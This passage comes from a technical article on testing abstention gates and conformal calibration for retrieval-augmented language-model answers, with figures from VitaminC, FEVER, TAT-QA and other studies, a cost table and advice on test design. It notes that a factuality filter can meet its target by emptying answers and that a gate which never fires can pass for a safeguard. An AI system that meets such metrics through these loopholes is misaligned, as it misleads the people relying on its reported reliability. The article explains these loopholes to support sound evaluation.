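If the new claim comes from the same source as the other 19, the score of its best supporting passage is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It reaches the cutoff in 18 of those places, so it has a 90% chance of doing so. This holds for any scoring model, however poor, as long as the old and new claims are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would make no statistical difference.

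(Papers on conformal methods call this 90% "coverage", in a different sense from the share of questions answered.)

The guarantee is an average over many calibration sets and many claims. With 19 labels, the true rate for a given cutoff typically differs from 90% by six or seven points, while with 999 labels it differs by about one. The rate can also be 99% for easy claims and 60% for hard ones.

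A 90% target also doesn't mean that a passage above the cutoff is 90% likely to be good. With that target on VitaminC, a dataset of claims about facts that changed between Wikipedia revisions, the sets of passages above the cutoff included a supporting passage 92.1% of the time, but they held 3.3 passages on average, and fewer than half of those supported the claim. A fixed cutoff chosen using the test answers did about as well, so the conformal method finds a suitable cutoff without using the test data but doesn't improve the score.

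The same confusion can arise with final answers. Suppose 300 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong and a conformal gate catches 90% of them, letting 30 through. If the gate also passes 600 of the 700 right answers, about 5% of the answers users see are wrong. If it passes only 100 right answers, about 23% are wrong, even though the gate still catches 90% of the wrong answers, as guaranteed.

Controlling the error rate among the answers users see takes a different method. That rate can rise or fall as the threshold loosens, so the loosest threshold that meets the target on the calibration data may miss it on new data. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct an exact example of this failure in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*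 (2026) instead requires an upper confidence bound on the error rate to meet the target. If 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, for example, the rate compared with the target is about 10%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval.

### How the guarantee fails

A change of domain breaks exchangeability. Jenkins and Cardei calibrated one cutoff on VitaminC and another on FEVER, both sets of claims to check against Wikipedia. The VitaminC cutoff kept any passage with a support probability of at least 0.08, while the FEVER cutoff required about 0.60. With the FEVER cutoff, the sets for VitaminC included a supporting passage only 77.9% of the time, instead of the intended 90%. Even on other FEVER claims, the FEVER cutoff reached only 83.3%, apparently because the calibration and test claims covered different Wikipedia pages.

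Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied a filter that deletes doubtful claims from an answer. When they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, the filter missed its factuality target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data let the filter meet the target again, but it then deleted every claim in many more answers. The usual measure counts an empty answer as fully factual, so a system can meet a strict target by returning empty answers. The team recommends also reporting how many answers are non-empty and how many still contain enough to answer the question.

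The guarantee can also hold when the gate is useless, and Sinha calls such a guarantee "operationally meaningless". If good and bad answers have similar scores, the gate can catch nearly all the bad ones only by flagging nearly everything. On HaluEval, Sinha's detector flagged every faithful answer for this reason.

When a cutoff is calibrated only on the top k retrieved passages, the calibration leaves out every question for which the search missed the correct passage. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, calibrated a cutoff this way on keyword-search scores, using the correct passages among the top ten. For example, if the search finds the correct passage for 70 out of 100 questions, a cutoff that keeps 90% of those passages will keep the correct one for only 63 questions.

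To detect this, the team measured the share of questions with at least one passage above the cutoff. With a 90% target, the share was 91.1% on Natural Questions but only 75.8% on FinQA and 61.4% on TAT-QA, two sets of financial questions. Removing the passages below the cutoff lowered the share of Llama 3's answers that a language-model judge accepted from 65.3% to 49.7% on TAT-QA and from 59.7% to 49.5% on FinQA. On datasets where the search worked well, filtering usually helped. On ExpertQA, for example, it raised the share of accepted answers from 53.0% to 59.5%.

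On TAT-QA, the filter left about 39% of questions with no passages, which probably explains much of the damage. A gate that declined those questions would have avoided some wrong answers but also withheld some right ones.

The method makes it 90% likely that a passage from the right source scores above the cutoff, given that the search found it. The study also reverses this guarantee, describing it as a 90% chance that a passage above the cutoff comes from the right source. The 91.1% figure counts questions where any passage passed, right or wrong, so it doesn't show how often the search found the right source. It's still a useful warning sign, because a developer can compute it on live questions without labels.

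The most serious gap is that these guarantees assume the evidence is available. Jenkins and Cardei ran their system on 60 live questions, which produced 194 claims. The search found no passage that supported or refuted 142 of them, yet the system didn't abstain on any of those 142.

### What to compare the gate with

A test should score the final answers as well as the passages, because a gate can pass better passages without improving the answers, and can even make the answers worse, as on TAT-QA. The test should also compare the results with several alternatives. The table reuses the earlier invented example, in which a system gets 70 of 100 questions right and a gate lets through 60 answers, 48 of them right. The figures for no retrieval are also invented.

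| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points, c = 1 | Points, c = 3 | Points, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 | −20 | −200 |
| Gate | 48 | 12 | 40 | 36 | 12 | −60 |
| Random gate of the same size | 42 | 18 | 40 | 24 | −12 | −120 |
| No retrieval | 30 | 15 | 55 | 15 | −15 | −105 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect gate | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

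With c = 1, the developer should remove the gate, since it withholds 22 right answers to stop 18 wrong ones. With c = 3, the gate is the best available option. With c = 9, declining everything is better, unless a stricter threshold can select answers that are more often right. At its current threshold, this gate is worth having only if a wrong answer does about 1.2 to 4 times as much harm as a right one does good.

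The random gate separates the effect of the score from the effect of answering fewer questions. The system without retrieval shows whether the passages help. The perfect gate shows the most that any score could add, which is sometimes little, as in Ren's test of the midwifery assistant.

Test results should report separately how many right answers the gate withheld. In a live product nobody sees these answers, so users will mostly complain about wrong ones, and the developer will be tempted to keep raising the threshold. One remedy is to run the gate silently for a few weeks before it goes live. The system records which answers the gate would have withheld, without withholding them, and someone then checks a sample of them to see whether they were right.

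### What to put in the test

The test set should include questions that the documents can't answer, in roughly the proportion that real users ask them. The most useful of these are near misses, such as a question about a year for which the company has no handbook, because off-topic questions are too easy for the gate to reject. Results for answerable and unanswerable questions should be reported separately, because otherwise a change in the mix of questions could look like a change in the gate's performance.

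Testing also needs at least one domain not used in training or tuning. SABER's predictors were trained on about 55,000 examples from the same datasets used to test them. When Zhu and colleagues left one dataset, ConflictBank, out of training, SABER's accuracy on it with Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.7% to 54.3%. SABER couldn't decline to answer in that experiment, so the effect on its risk-coverage curve is unknown.

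Geissler and colleagues saw a smaller drop with a second tool, which uses the model's attention to its prompt to predict whether an answer is consistent with the passages. Its AUROC fell by up to 16% on groups of datasets it hadn't trained on. A version that also used attention to the question and the system's instructions did better. The team suspects that this version had learned shortcuts, such as that answers about finance are more often wrong, which would be a good reason to distrust it. But its advantage was largest on unfamiliar datasets, where shortcuts tied to particular domains should work poorly.

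Another basic check is whether the gate ever fires. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of questions about images and documents, one gate withheld answers when the model rated its confidence 1 out of 5, the lowest rating. It caught only 14 of 253 unanswerable questions because the model hardly ever gave that rating. Such a gate withholds few right answers, so it looks harmless in testing, and its owner may believe the product has a safeguard. The gate should also fire much less often on ordinary questions, as BeliefRAG's correction rule did.

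### How many answers are enough

A small test can't show that a gate's error rate is very low, even if the gate makes no errors. If 1% of the answers a gate accepts are wrong, a sample of 300 accepted answers still has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after an error-free test is 3 divided by the number of accepted answers, so bringing that limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 accepted answers without an error.

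Every rate in the results should therefore come with an interval. In the example above, 48 right out of 60 is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 88%. Jenkins and Cardei report that in their live test, the system included a supporting passage for 17 of the 18 claims that had one, with an interval from 74% to 99%. The true rate could meet their 90% target or fall well below it.

The test questions must also be different from the ones used to choose the threshold, since the best of many thresholds may have scored well by luck. With few labels, it's better to try three or four thresholds than many closely spaced ones.

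### When to test again

A new embedding model can change the scale of the scores, and a new answering model changes which answers are right, even if the search stays the same. Adding documents is easier to overlook because no software changes when, for example, a company uploads its old handbooks.

The developer should keep the labeled questions and rerun them after each of these changes. Between tests, the developer can watch the share of live questions that pass the gate. A sudden jump means something has changed, but a steady share doesn't prove that nothing has gone wrong, because an old handbook can pass just as easily as the current one. The developer also needs to update the expected answers. If the parental leave policy changes and the test set doesn't, the test will count the right answer as wrong and score the gate higher for withholding it.
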